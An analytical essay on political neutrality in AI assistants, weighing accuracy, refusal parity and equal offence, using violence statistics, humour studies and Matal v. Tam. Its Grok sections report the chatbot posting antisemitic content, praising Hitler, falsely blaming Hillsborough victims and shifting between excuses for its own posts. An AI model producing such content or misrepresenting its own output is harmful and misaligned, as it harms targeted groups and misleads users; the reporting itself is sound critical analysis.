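The United States has no official, comprehensive public database of domestic terrorism (KALW, 2025), so researchers compile their own. Two of the main counts come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) and from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

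| Source | What it counts | Period | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Deaths | Decade to mid-2025 | 13 | 112 |
| CSIS | Attacks and plots per year | 2016–2024 (left), 2011–2024 (right) | 4 | 20 |
| CSIS | Attacks and plots | 1 January to 4 July 2025 | 5 | 1 |
| Cato Institute | Murders | 1975–2025 | 68 | 363 |
| Cato Institute | Murders, without the two deadliest attacks | 1975–2025 | 68 | 195 |

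On these figures, Grok's answer was right about the period the user asked about, and Musk was wrong to call it false. Grok's numbers were less reliable. It reported more deaths from left-wing violence and fewer from right-wing violence than CSIS did, and it did not say how it defined either kind of violence.

The period matters a great deal. In September 2025, it was accurate to say that the left had carried out more attacks than the right that year, for the first time in more than 30 years of CSIS data. In the Cato Institute's figures, leaving out the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, cuts the ratio of right-wing to left-wing murders from about 5.3 to 2.9. The last row also leaves out the attacks of 11 September 2001, but these count as Islamist and so affect neither column.

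Counts of political violence also depend on definitions. CSIS counts premeditated violence meant to achieve political goals through a broad psychological impact. That probably excludes spontaneous rioting, which many conservatives have in mind when they call the left violent. The Cato Institute counts only attacks that killed someone. Both classify violence by incels (men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners) as right-wing and black nationalist or black supremacist violence as left-wing. Each choice is disputable, though the Cato Institute reports that reclassifying its few incel killers barely changes the totals.

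The 2025 reversal is the weakest finding in the table. Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) criticizes CSIS for basing it on five incidents without explaining why it left out others. One omitted case involved a 17-year-old neo-Nazi accused of killing his mother and stepfather as part of a plot to assassinate Trump. Five more right-wing cases would have reversed the result. Another dataset, which one of the critique's co-authors used to help produce, recorded 154 terrorist attacks and plots of all kinds in the first half of 2025, with very mixed motives. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat*, which examines 556 far-left cases, also does not show a simple surge or decline.

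### What each definition requires of the answer

Putting accuracy first requires an answer close to Grok's, but with the definitions stated. After September 2025, the answer should also have mentioned the rise in left-wing attacks and how few incidents the comparison rested on. Grok's claim that, according to surveys, both sides increasingly justify violence was the most balanced sentence in its answer and probably the weakest. The Cato Institute describes follow-up interviews in which many people who had told pollsters they supported political violence turned out to mean court orders or resistance to a dictator.

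When another user asked Grok why the left was "so murderously violent", it replied that the evidence did not support the claim. Refusal parity means it should answer the same question about the right with equal care. Putting accuracy first requires a correction there too, because the people in these datasets are a tiny minority of either side. In this case, applying one standard of evidence corrects both sides by a similar amount. CSIS cites research in which fewer than 4% of Americans supported partisan violence, while Democrats thought 45.5% of Republicans supported partisan murder and Republicans thought 42% of Democrats did.

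Viewpoint balance requires that conservatives recognise their own case in the answer. They might want it to mention riots, arson and attacks on the police, since left-wing attackers killed 13 people in the CSIS data and ten of them were police officers. Liberals might want the total number of deaths. An answer that includes all of this can be both accurate and fair to each view. The two definitions require different answers only if one side insists that the answer rate both sides' violence as equal.

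Offending both sides equally does not help an assistant answer whether left-wing or right-wing extremists have been more violent. An assistant could meet that standard with two equally harsh jokes about them, or with an insulting answer that called both sides equally murderous, which would be false balance.

### Values, experts and selection

Accuracy cannot settle disputes about values, and even the question about violence involves one. Some people think the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 did more political damage than a mass shooting with more victims. The Cato Institute grants that giving extra weight to prominent victims is intuitively appealing, but it knows of no consistent way to do so and therefore counts every murder equally. An assistant can report that choice and explain why some people reject it. Most of the disagreement about abortion is about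 values, so putting accuracy first helps an assistant much less there, and viewpoint balance is more useful.

Experts can also be slanted. Four people independently coded the killers' ideologies in the Cato Institute's data and agreed 95.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.939. That suggests others would sort the killers in much the same way under the same rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are fair, since four coders can share an assumption. Openness was a better safeguard, because it let internet critics find errors in an earlier version. Those errors had slightly overcounted the victims of right-wing killers and slightly undercounted the victims of left-wing ones. Correcting them made a net change of under 1% of all victims. An assistant has good reason to trust sources that opponents can check, and to name them.

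Training a model to be truthful may also introduce a political slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, on datasets of true and false statements. The reward models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones on the same topic. Many of these political statements were opinions about what the government should do, which facts alone cannot prove or disprove, so the result does not show that the truth leans left. The slant could have come from the datasets, or from associations the models had learned before this training.

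The experiment used models that are now old, so it is better evidence of a possible problem than of how assistants behave today. Most default answers in the 2026 survey by Stray and colleagues still pleased liberals more, but the survey did not test whether truthfulness training was the cause.

The hardest problem for putting accuracy first is Stray's point that people can mislead with true facts. After CSIS published its report, a White House deputy press secretary posted a chart from a news summary of it and blamed Democrats for a 30-year high in left-wing terrorism. CSIS had reported that 2025 was on course for such a high. But the same chart showed that right-wing attacks had been far more common for most of those 30 years, and CSIS had warned that its categories do not correspond to the political parties. A Democrat could mislead just as easily by answering a question about 2025 with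 the death toll for the whole decade.

Checking each sentence of an answer against the evidence would not reveal what the answer left out. An assistant that puts accuracy first must also ask whether a reader would change their mind on learning what was omitted. The people an omission hurts are usually the most likely to notice it, so even a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to show its assistant's answers to people on both sides.

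## Whether equal offence treats political views equally

An assistant that offends every group equally is not necessarily neutral among political views. Getting from one to the other takes five assumptions:

- An assistant that treats two groups alike also treats their political views alike.
- Each group has an obvious counterpart to compare it with.
- An assistant that is equally willing to mock two groups will mock them equally often.
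- Equal mockery has equal effects.
- Mockery does not itself favour any political view.

People make a similar inference about each other. In five preregistered studies with 4,663 participants, Belmi and colleagues (*The “Equal-Opportunity Jerk” Defense*, 2022) found that observers judged a sexist man to be less sexist if he was also rude to men, because he then seemed not to notice gender. Belmi objects in UVA Darden's *equal opportunity jerk defense* that "sexism and rudeness are not mutually exclusive", so a man can believe demeaning things about women and also be rude to men.

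The observers weren't necessarily reasoning badly, though. *On the Equal-Opportunity Jerk “Defense”* (2026), a commentary based on experiments with 6,968 Americans, found the same drop in perceived sexism but explained it as a reasonable response to evidence. In a made-up example, 100 men insult a female colleague. Of these, 50 are sexists who are polite to men, 20 are sexists who insult everybody, and 30 are not sexist but insult everybody. Without knowing how one of these men treats other men, an observer should put the chance that he is sexist at 70%. Learning that he insults men too rules out the first 50, so the chance falls to 20 in 50, or 40%.

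His rudeness to men is evidence in his favour, but a 40% chance of sexism is still high. Participants in the commentary's experiments seem to have recognised this, since they still thought the man's actions were sexist and punished him more when he was also rude to men. Similarly, a user who learns that an assistant also mocks the other party has some reason to trust it more. But testers can ask the assistant about each policy, so nobody has to guess its slant from its manners.

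### Insulting a party and describing its policies

An assistant can insult both parties equally while arguing for one policy, because an insult targets a person or group and a political view is usually a claim about what should be done. It might joke that Democrats are too cowardly to tax billionaires and that Republicans are too greedy to. The jokes are about equally rude, and both imply that the government should tax billionaires. Another assistant might joke that Republicans are too spineless to close the border and that Democrats are too naive to. A comparison test that graded only harshness would show no difference in how either assistant treats the parties, even though the two assistants promote quite different policies.

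We also can't tell from equal insults how an assistant explains a policy when nobody wants a joke. An assistant that mocks landlords and tenants equally harshly could still write three paragraphs on the case for rent control and then say that only greedy landlords oppose it.

The best reply is to apply the rule to positions as well as groups, so that the assistant must be as ready to ridicule the case for taxing billionaires as the case against it. The rule would then cover both pairs of jokes, and the ridicule might inform people, since a good joke about a policy often depends on a real weakness in it. But ridicule still doesn't give any policy the fair hearing that Mill wanted.

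A defender could also limit the definition to jokes and use another for summaries, speeches and factual questions. That is sensible, but it gives up the larger claim that equal offence makes an assistant politically neutral. Even if bias is just inconsistency, as Phan and colleagues argue, consistency in an assistant's jokes shows only that the jokes are unbiased.

### Choosing the matching target

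Judging whether an assistant is equally harsh to both sides requires deciding what the other side is. This is easiest with two large rival parties, but even there the choice of politician matters. Comparing jokes about Barack Obama with jokes about Ronald Reagan is a different test from comparing them with jokes about Richard Nixon, who resigned over Watergate. In a parliament with six parties, the green party's counterpart could be the party that most opposes climate policy, the party closest to it in size, or the one that competes for the same voters.

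Religions are harder because their standing varies from place to place. Phan and colleagues pair Islam, coded as left, with Christianity, coded as right. Americans will recognise why, but the coding reflects who tends to defend Muslims in American politics more than what Muslims believe, and many devout Muslims have conservative views on sex and the family. The coding would make little sense in Egypt, where most people are Muslim and Christians are the minority.

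One could instead match religions by their local standing. In the United States, the counterpart of Islam might then be another small faith, such as Judaism or Mormonism. An assistant there that mocks Christianity freely but goes easy on Islam and Judaism would be biased if Islam's counterpart is Christianity, but consistent if it is Judaism. Kim and colleagues found that four models refused an average of 73% of requests for a Christian's joke about Muslims, but 60% of requests for a Muslim's joke about Christians. Whether that gap is unfair likewise depends partly on whether a minority should get extra protection, which the political sides disagree about.

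Nazism has no obvious counterpart. Each candidate below has some logic to it, but choosing any of them involves a political judgement.

| Candidate | Reason for choosing it | Judgement it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Stalinism | Another dictatorship that killed millions | The worst of the left and the worst of the right are comparable |
| Socialism | The opposite end of a left–right line | Nazism represents the right in the way socialism represents the left |
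| Antifascist groups | Active opponents of Nazis | Nazis and the people who resist them are rival camps of the same kind |
| Jews | The people Nazis most wanted to destroy | A persecuted people is one side of a political dispute |

The first row is the easiest to defend, though plenty of people on the left would object to it. Conservatives would have good reason to object to the second, and hardly anyone except a neo-Nazi would accept the last. The choice also affects what the assistant has to write. A savage joke about Nazis can draw on genocide and a war of conquest. To be just as savage about antifascist groups, the assistant would have to sacrifice accuracy by exaggerating or making things up.

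A defender can answer that an assistant doesn't need to decide which groups are counterparts to be willing to joke about any of them. It writes a joke about Nazis when someone asks for one, and a joke about antifascists when someone asks for that. This is a good answer about willingness, but symmetric provocation also requires the jokes to be equally harsh, and judging that means comparing them.

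A tester could avoid pairing opponents by comparing every group with one fixed reference group. Phan and colleagues do this in a separate test of how much models value different people's lives, comparing racial groups with white people and political orientations with moderates. The same method would work for jokes, and the tester would not need to find an opposite for Nazism. But someone would still have to choose the reference group. And if the jokes about Nazis were harsher than the jokes about moderates, as most people would hope, the tester could not tell from the score whether the difference was fair.

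### When users ask for more jokes about one side

If an assistant receives 900 requests to mock group A and 100 to mock group B, and grants them all with equal harshness, it produces nine attacks on A for every one on B. This happens even though it is equally willing to mock either group.

Refusing more requests doesn't change that ratio as long as the assistant refuses the same share from each side. If it grants a share w of the requests, it writes 900w attacks on A and 100w on B, which is still nine to one. The developer can make the output equal only by treating the requests unequally, by adding attacks that nobody asked for, or by refusing everyone:

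| Policy | Attacks on A | Attacks on B | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant every request | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Grant half the requests about each group | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Stop at 100 attacks on each group | 100 | 100 | 800, all about A |
| Grant every request and add 800 attacks on B | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Refuse every request | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Equal totals may not be the right goal, because groups differ in size. An assistant that grants every request might produce 900 attacks on group A and 100 on group B. If A has 90 million supporters and B has 10 million, each group receives 10 attacks per million people. If A has 1 million and B has 99 million, A receives 900 attacks per million people and B receives about one.

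The natural reply is that the users chose the targets. Patten's town did not wrong its cricketers by opening the field to every sport, even though softball benefited far more, and an assistant that grants every request is in the same position. This reply is convincing for private conversations. If 900 people each want a joke about the prime minister and 100 want one about the leader of the opposition, that imbalance is normal in satire, and no user loses anything because of what others asked for.

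This reply is less convincing when the assistant posts its jokes in public, where the members of A see the total. The 900 requests might also come from 20 people running a campaign, in which case the assistant would be amplifying a small group rather than reflecting what its users want. Developers also influence who their users are. A company that advertises its assistant as a way to attack one side will attract people who want to do that, so it is partly responsible for the imbalance in requests. A developer that relies on this reply should at least publish how many requests it receives about each group.

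### Equal jokes with unequal effects

Two jokes can be equally offensive to one reader and not to another. *Where's your sense of humor?* (Buie, Ford and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 449 people, using memes that violated different moral principles. Liberals were more offended than conservatives by memes that violated principles protecting individuals, such as fairness and not causing harm. Conservatives were the more offended group when memes violated principles that hold groups together, such as loyalty and respect for authority. A developer trying to pick equally harsh jokes would therefore choose different ones depending on whether the graders were all liberals or all conservatives.

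Thomas Ford, one of the psychologists behind that study, has long argued that besides causing offence, jokes about a group can make people more willing to discriminate against it. McLatchie and Thomae (2023) summarise his prejudiced norm theory in *Sexist jokes don’t appear to increase rape proclivity among men*. According to the theory, a joke puts listeners in a playful frame of mind, in which they stop judging what they hear. Listeners who go along with the joke conclude that the people around them tolerate prejudice, and those who were already prejudiced then feel free to show it.

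On this theory, jokes release prejudice that people already have, so their effect should depend on the target. Most people think it is fine to dislike terrorists and racists, so a joke about them has little hidden prejudice to release. But attitudes to Muslims and gay people were divided, and many Americans who disliked these groups kept it to themselves. Ford and his colleagues tested this prediction in three experiments, published in 2014.

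In the first experiment, 101 non-Muslim Americans reported how they felt about Muslims and then imagined working in a clothes shop. Each read colleagues' jokes about Muslims, equally disparaging serious remarks, or neutral jokes. They then read about a manager who kept a new Muslim employee in the stockroom because of her burqa, and said how bad they would feel if they had done the same. In the second experiment, 205 people read jokes and then played a prison warden who decided how much access Muslim or terrorist prisoners had to showers, books, visits and other things. In the third, 162 white heterosexual students divided $21,600 of budget cuts among four student organisations, believing that the university would consider their advice. For half the students, one of the four was a gay and lesbian association; for the rest, it was an association for "the continued political and social advancement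 of White people".

The table shows how strongly participants' prejudice against each group predicted worse treatment of it, or less guilt about treating it badly. Zero means no relationship, and higher numbers mean a stronger one.

| Experiment and group | After jokes about the group | After neutral jokes |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Muslim employee | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 2: Muslim prisoners | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 2: Terrorist prisoners | −0.12 | 0.13 |
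| 3: Gay student association | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 3: White student association | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Jokes about Muslims and gay people strengthened the link between prejudice and bad treatment. For terrorists and racists, the link was not statistically significant after any of the jokes. The serious remarks about Muslims in the first experiment also had little effect, with a figure of 0.17, so the humour seems to have mattered more than the hostility. Jokes about terrorists raised the figure to 0.62 among people deciding about Muslim prisoners. An assistant that mocked only extremists might therefore still hurt a group that people associate with them.

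If these results are right, an assistant that wrote equally harsh jokes about gay people and racists would do more harm to gay people. But the experiments were small, and the third had only about 27 people in each condition. The test comparing the two student associations was right on the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and a figure of 0.30 for the white association does not prove that jokes about racists have no effect. In the second and third experiments, the jokes had no significant effect on participants as a whole, only on how closely their behaviour followed their prejudice.

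Later studies have had mixed results. In *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice*, Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford (2019) found a similar pattern in Santiago, Chile. People thought prejudice against gay men was more acceptable after reading jokes about them than after reading serious insults or no insults. Jokes about politicians had no such effect, presumably because people there already thought prejudice against politicians was completely acceptable.

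McLatchie and Thomae failed to replicate a related finding. In 2013, Thomae and a co-author had reported that sexist jokes made men who were hostile to women more likely to say they might commit rape. McLatchie and Thomae found no such effect in two preregistered replications with 530 men in all, and in the first, the difference was significant in the opposite direction. Combining the original with the replications gave a Bayes factor of 0.04, meaning the data were about 25 times as likely if the jokes did not have this effect on hostile men as if they did. McLatchie and Thomae did not check whether participants were paying attention, and they don't think their results refute the whole theory. Still, the failure to replicate is a reason to be cautious about Ford's experiments, which used small samples and looked for the same kind of pattern.

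A recent experiment comes closer to testing equal offence directly. Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, showed 384 people one of two clips from the same Anthony Jeselnik stand-up show, one mocking women and the other about babies on planes. Pilot viewers had rated the clips about equally offensive, at 4.6 and 4.3 out of 7. Contrary to the theory, the sexist clip did not noticeably change how far people endorsed patronising stereotypes of women. But it slightly reduced women's interest in taking a leadership role, and not men's. One small effect from one comedian's jokes is weak evidence, but it does show how equally offensive jokes could affect groups differently.

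A defender can reply that equal effects are impossible to achieve, as Rawls thought, so an assistant should be judged only on how it treats people. Jokes can also help the group they seem to insult. In The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?*, Ford gives the example of Chris Rock, who opened the 2016 Academy Awards by calling them the "White People's Choice Awards". Such jokes can undermine prejudice if the audience understands what the comedian is doing. An assistant can't easily ensure that its audience understands, because a user can copy its joke to people who don't know why it was written.

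On balance, the objection from effects is weak against jokes about parties and their leaders. The Chilean result suggests that mocking politicians does not make people more prejudiced against them, and politicians can answer back. The objection is more serious for jokes about religious and sexual minorities. Although the evidence is shaky, a developer can reasonably take account of a likely harm without promising that every joke will have equal effects.

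### Whether giving offence is a viewpoint

In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the government argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that a law against disparaging trademarks was neutral because it applied equally to any trademark that demeaned or offended, whoever the target was. The law covered trademarks that disparage people, institutions, beliefs or national symbols. The trademark office had used it to refuse to register The Slants, the name of Simon Tam's Asian American dance-rock band. The name is a slur for people of Asian descent, and the members hoped that using it themselves would make it less hurtful.

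All eight justices who took part rejected that argument, in two opinions with four votes each. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was even-handed in one sense, since it covered trademarks that damned Democrats and Republicans, or capitalists and socialists. But he concluded that it still discriminated by viewpoint, because "giving offense is a viewpoint". He called the law a "happy-talk clause" that would have blocked even a trademark saying "Down with racists".

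Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out that the law let people register a friendly trademark about any subject but not a hostile one. If that counted as neutral, he wrote, so would a law that let people praise public officials but never condemn them. Stopping all sides from criticising their opponents therefore made the law more of a restriction on viewpoints.

The ruling doesn't bind AI developers, because it concerned a state restriction on private speakers. Kennedy noted that even the government may choose a viewpoint when it speaks for itself, and a private company has at least as much freedom to decide how its assistant talks. But his reasoning also applies to an assistant that refuses all political mockery. Such an assistant will write a flattering poem for a user who admires a minister but won't write a joke for a user who finds the minister ridiculous. Applying this rule to both parties'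 ministers would treat the parties equally but would still favour people who admire politicians over people who despise them.

The same reasoning counts against an assistant that is rude about everyone by default. If it calls every politician a crook, it treats the parties equally, but "they're all crooks" is a political opinion that helps candidates who run against the establishment. Liberals and conservatives also don't find rudeness equally welcome. In the experiments by Buie and colleagues, conservatives judged the memes more favourably overall than liberals did, because they were more likely to think that a joke is only a joke. An assistant that insulted both sides equally might therefore suit conservatives better.

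Defenders of symmetric provocation can fairly reply that the assistant could let the user choose the tone. It would write a savage joke or a courteous criticism on request, whichever party the user wants to target. Kennedy's opinion supports this version, since he wrote that people have a right to argue for their positions "in particular ways, as the speaker chooses". But an assistant that does this is fair because it grants matched requests on the same terms, which is refusal parity, and offence is only one of the things a user can ask for.

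## What xAI's Grok did when told not to fear giving offence

Anyone on X can tag xAI's Grok in a post and it replies publicly, so outsiders have seen a good deal of what it writes. In July 2025 it praised Hitler while under an instruction not to be afraid to offend. In March 2026 it wrote vulgar attacks on football clubs and religions at users' request.

### The instructions xAI published

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after an embarrassment. On 14 May 2025, Grok started to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. According to Neowin (2025), the company did not say who, but admitted that the change had bypassed its usual review. It promised to post future prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This was the second such incident that year.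 In February, Czopek reports, users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had thought it would help.

*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* records that the prompt xAI published in May instructed Grok to stick only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". The prompt also said that Grok was "extremely skeptical" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". For a button that explains posts, xAI asked for "truthful and based insights" ("based" is approving slang for saying what one thinks, regardless of who objects). These instructions came closest to putting accuracy first, and none of them were about giving offence. However, an assistant that is sceptical mainly of mainstream sources does not apply the same standard of evidence to everyone.

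*xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* quotes several lines that xAI added to Grok's instructions on Sunday 6 July, two days after Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". One allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In another, xAI told Grok to find sources "representing all parties" and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, adding that it did not need to tell the user about that assumption.

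Users soon noticed a difference in Grok's answers. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

### The posts of 8 July 2025

Two days later, Grok said a woman in a screenshot was the owner of an X account under the name Steinberg. It called her a "radical leftist" who was celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and made an insinuating remark about her surname. When users asked what it meant, it said that the name was Jewish and gave a string of stereotypes about Jews. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the video in the screenshot to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods. The woman seems to have had no connection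 to the account.

A user then asked which historical figure was best suited to "deal with this problem". Grok named Hitler and, when questioned further, described camps approvingly. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which John Hickenlooper and other US lawmakers from both parties sent to Musk.

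As complaints came in, Grok defended its remarks about Jews with phrases like "truth ain't always comfy", but later described the name MechaHitler as "pure satire". Calling a remark an uncomfortable truth implies that it was meant literally, whereas calling it satire implies that it wasn't. If an assistant uses whichever excuse suits the complaint, readers can't tell which of its posts to take literally.

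### The three lines xAI blamed

xAI apologised late on 11 July and gave a technical explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces most of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds the bot brought back some old instructions that xAI had retired. They stayed live for 16 hours. In a passage that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

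To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three instructions, which Willison also reproduces:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should work out a post's tone, context and language, and match them in its answer.
- It should answer as a person would and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the original post said.

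These three instructions could work together. Suppose someone posts an antisemitic joke and tags Grok. The second instruction calls for a reply in the same tone, the third discourages a dull reply such as a refusal, and the first removes a reason for holding back. Grok's answer then becomes part of the thread, so the next user who tags it may get a reply that matches an even nastier conversation. xAI said that the instructions made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already introduced, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". In particular, it said that the instruction about tone made Grok follow earlier posts when it should have responded responsibly or refused.

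On this account, willingness to offend was only one cause, and xAI did not say how much each instruction contributed. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The instruction about tone is a crude form of what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, in which an assistant mirrors each user's slant. Its wording is the same for everybody, so a thread full of communists should in principle have got a communist reply. What Grok posted depended on which users were prompting it, and NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts were goading it to recommend a second Holocaust.

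### What the explanation leaves out

Some posts had no such provocation. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok used 88, a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", without context or prompting, and brought up the name Steinberg unasked in other posts. Matching the tone of a thread cannot explain material that was not in the thread. The other two lines might explain it, if the model had learned from its training text which remarks usually go with being politically incorrect. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute made a similar point to Czopek, saying that turning up political incorrectness produces a great deal of it.

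The dates fit xAI's account fairly well. Sixteen hours after the update was about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, roughly when Grok began to disown its posts. However, Engadget described a turn to antisemitism over "the last couple days". The phrase is loose, but if it's accurate, the antisemitic posts began before the old instructions returned.

Outsiders could not have found those instructions. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people who are politically correct does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He had first suspected the lines added on 6 July, as anyone relying on the published prompts would have. xAI evidently had doubts about them too, since on 8 July it removed the line permitting politically incorrect claims.

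Because the text is missing, nobody outside xAI could repeat the ablations with confidence that the setup was the same. xAI's explanation may still be true, since retired code could well have reached the bot by a route that the published prompts did not cover. But if xAI had used the three lines before, and Grok had not praised Hitler then, something else must have changed. The new lines of 6 July are an obvious candidate, and the two sets of instructions may have been worse together than either was alone.

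The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted in Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”*, raised a different objection. He wrote that other companies' models can't be pushed into Nazism by a small change to the system prompt. Even if the prompt triggered the posts, the model must have been unusually easy to trigger. This is a good reason to doubt xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Bicking's claim about other models is broader than anyone has tested, but he is right to distinguish the trigger from the model's weakness. xAI is probably correct about the trigger, but it said very little about the weakness. Grok had also already expressed scepticism about the Holocaust death toll in May, which xAI blamed on the unauthorised change.

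### Why July was not a test of equal offence

Grok's targets in July were mainly Jews and people it took to be left-wing. It also posted tirades in other languages, and Turkey blocked some access to it, so it had other targets too. But neither NPR nor Czopek describes a comparable attack on conservatives or Christians. The line telling Grok not to fear giving offence was also one-sided, since it named only the politically correct.

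xAI never told Grok to offend everybody equally, so a defender of symmetric provocation can fairly say that the episode does not discredit the principle. But anyone who wants to build such an assistant still has a practical problem. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. If the insults in a model's training text fall mostly on a few groups, an instruction to offend everyone could still produce insults mostly about those groups. The developer would have to measure the output rather than rely on the wording of the prompt.

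A high score for even-handedness is not enough to show that an assistant is politically neutral. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, later scored 96% in Anthropic's test of whether an assistant helps different political sides equally. It was a newer model with different instructions, and the test doesn't measure how an assistant behaves in a thread full of neo-Nazis.

### The New York Times test of successive prompts

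xAI rewrote Grok's instructions several times that summer, and The New York Times measured the effect on ordinary political questions in September 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They put them to Grok through its programming interface, each time supplying a system prompt that xAI had used at a different date. The changes they had to deal with were roughly these:

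| Date in 2025 | Instructions |
|---|---|
| May | Hold to truth-seeking and neutrality |
| 6 July | Do not avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated |
| 7–8 July | Three retired lines return for 16 hours |
| 8 July | xAI removes the line on politically incorrect claims |
| 11 July | Be more independent and do not blindly trust mainstream media |
| 15 July | xAI restores a prompt that allows politically incorrect claims |

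By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The Times also found, in a passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. With 41 questions, that is at least 21 shifts to the right and around 14 to the left. The leftward shifts suggest that xAI could not steer the model precisely, even if it wanted to.

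One question was which political side had been more violent since 2016. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents, the reverse of the answer Musk had objected to in June. Figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies contradict the July answer for that period. The July prompt required politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated, but Grok made an unsubstantiated one.

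A second answer changed after Musk complained directly. Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk said he would fix this by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, which WBUR (2025) notes is in line with Musk's position. Because Musk announced the correction in advance, outsiders have stronger evidence than usual about the aim of the change.

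The Times also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the slant on these questions came largely from the instructions. This is consistent with Bicking's point about hate speech, because a model can give moderate answers to survey questions by default and still be too easy to push into extremism.

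The test measured only the direction in which answers moved, so an answer that moved right could still be left of centre. If the reporters used only published prompts, they could not have included the three lines that xAI blamed for the posts of 8 July. Recreating an old prompt also leaves out the threads on X that Grok was replying to.

xAI's later revisions in July are odd for a company that advertises spicy answers. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, Grok could still make politically incorrect claims, but they now needed "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". If a user demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok could ignore the demand and give a non-partisan one. xAI also found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk had said, so on 15 July it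 told the model to rely on "independent analysis" instead. These are instructions for accuracy and restraint, and an assistant that followed them would often refuse to take up a user's invitation to attack one side.

### The "vulgar" requests of March 2026

In early March 2026, users on X began asking Grok for "vulgar", unrestrained comments about things they disliked. According to a Sky News analysis reported in Harris (2026), *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, Grok wrote profane and racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism, insulted the city of Liverpool, and blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died. When an account with the branding of the Glasgow football club Celtic asked it not to hold back about Celtic's rivals, Rangers, Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 disaster at the club's own stadium.

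Manchester United complained about Grok's posts on the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people, including eight of the club's players. Liverpool also complained. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reports that the offending posts included one about the death of Liverpool forward Diogo Jota.

The claim about Hillsborough is false. The police at first blamed Liverpool supporters, but the victims' families campaigned for decades to correct the record, and new inquests in 2016 concluded that the dead had been unlawfully killed.

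When users protested, Grok replied that the post was "prompted, exaggerated" football banter that a user had asked for. It added that the post could not be hate speech under UK law, which protects characteristics such as race and religion but not support for a football club. But prosecutors have been bringing cases against fans who mock the Hillsborough disaster in chants. Grok's legal argument also fails for its other targets, because it listed religion as a protected characteristic and had just abused two religions. The language model generated this defence of its own earlier output, much as it had in July, and the defence was not xAI's considered position.

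The UK government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said that the Online Safety Act requires chatbots like Grok to prevent illegal hateful and abusive material. Ofcom, which enforces the act, was aware of the posts and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* (Vurley, 2026) reported that X had opened an investigation. X deleted the posts that Sky News had flagged, but Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* found others still visible on 9 March. The day before Harris's report appeared, Musk posted that "only Grok speaks the truth". X had announced no change to Grok's safeguards by the time the report appeared.

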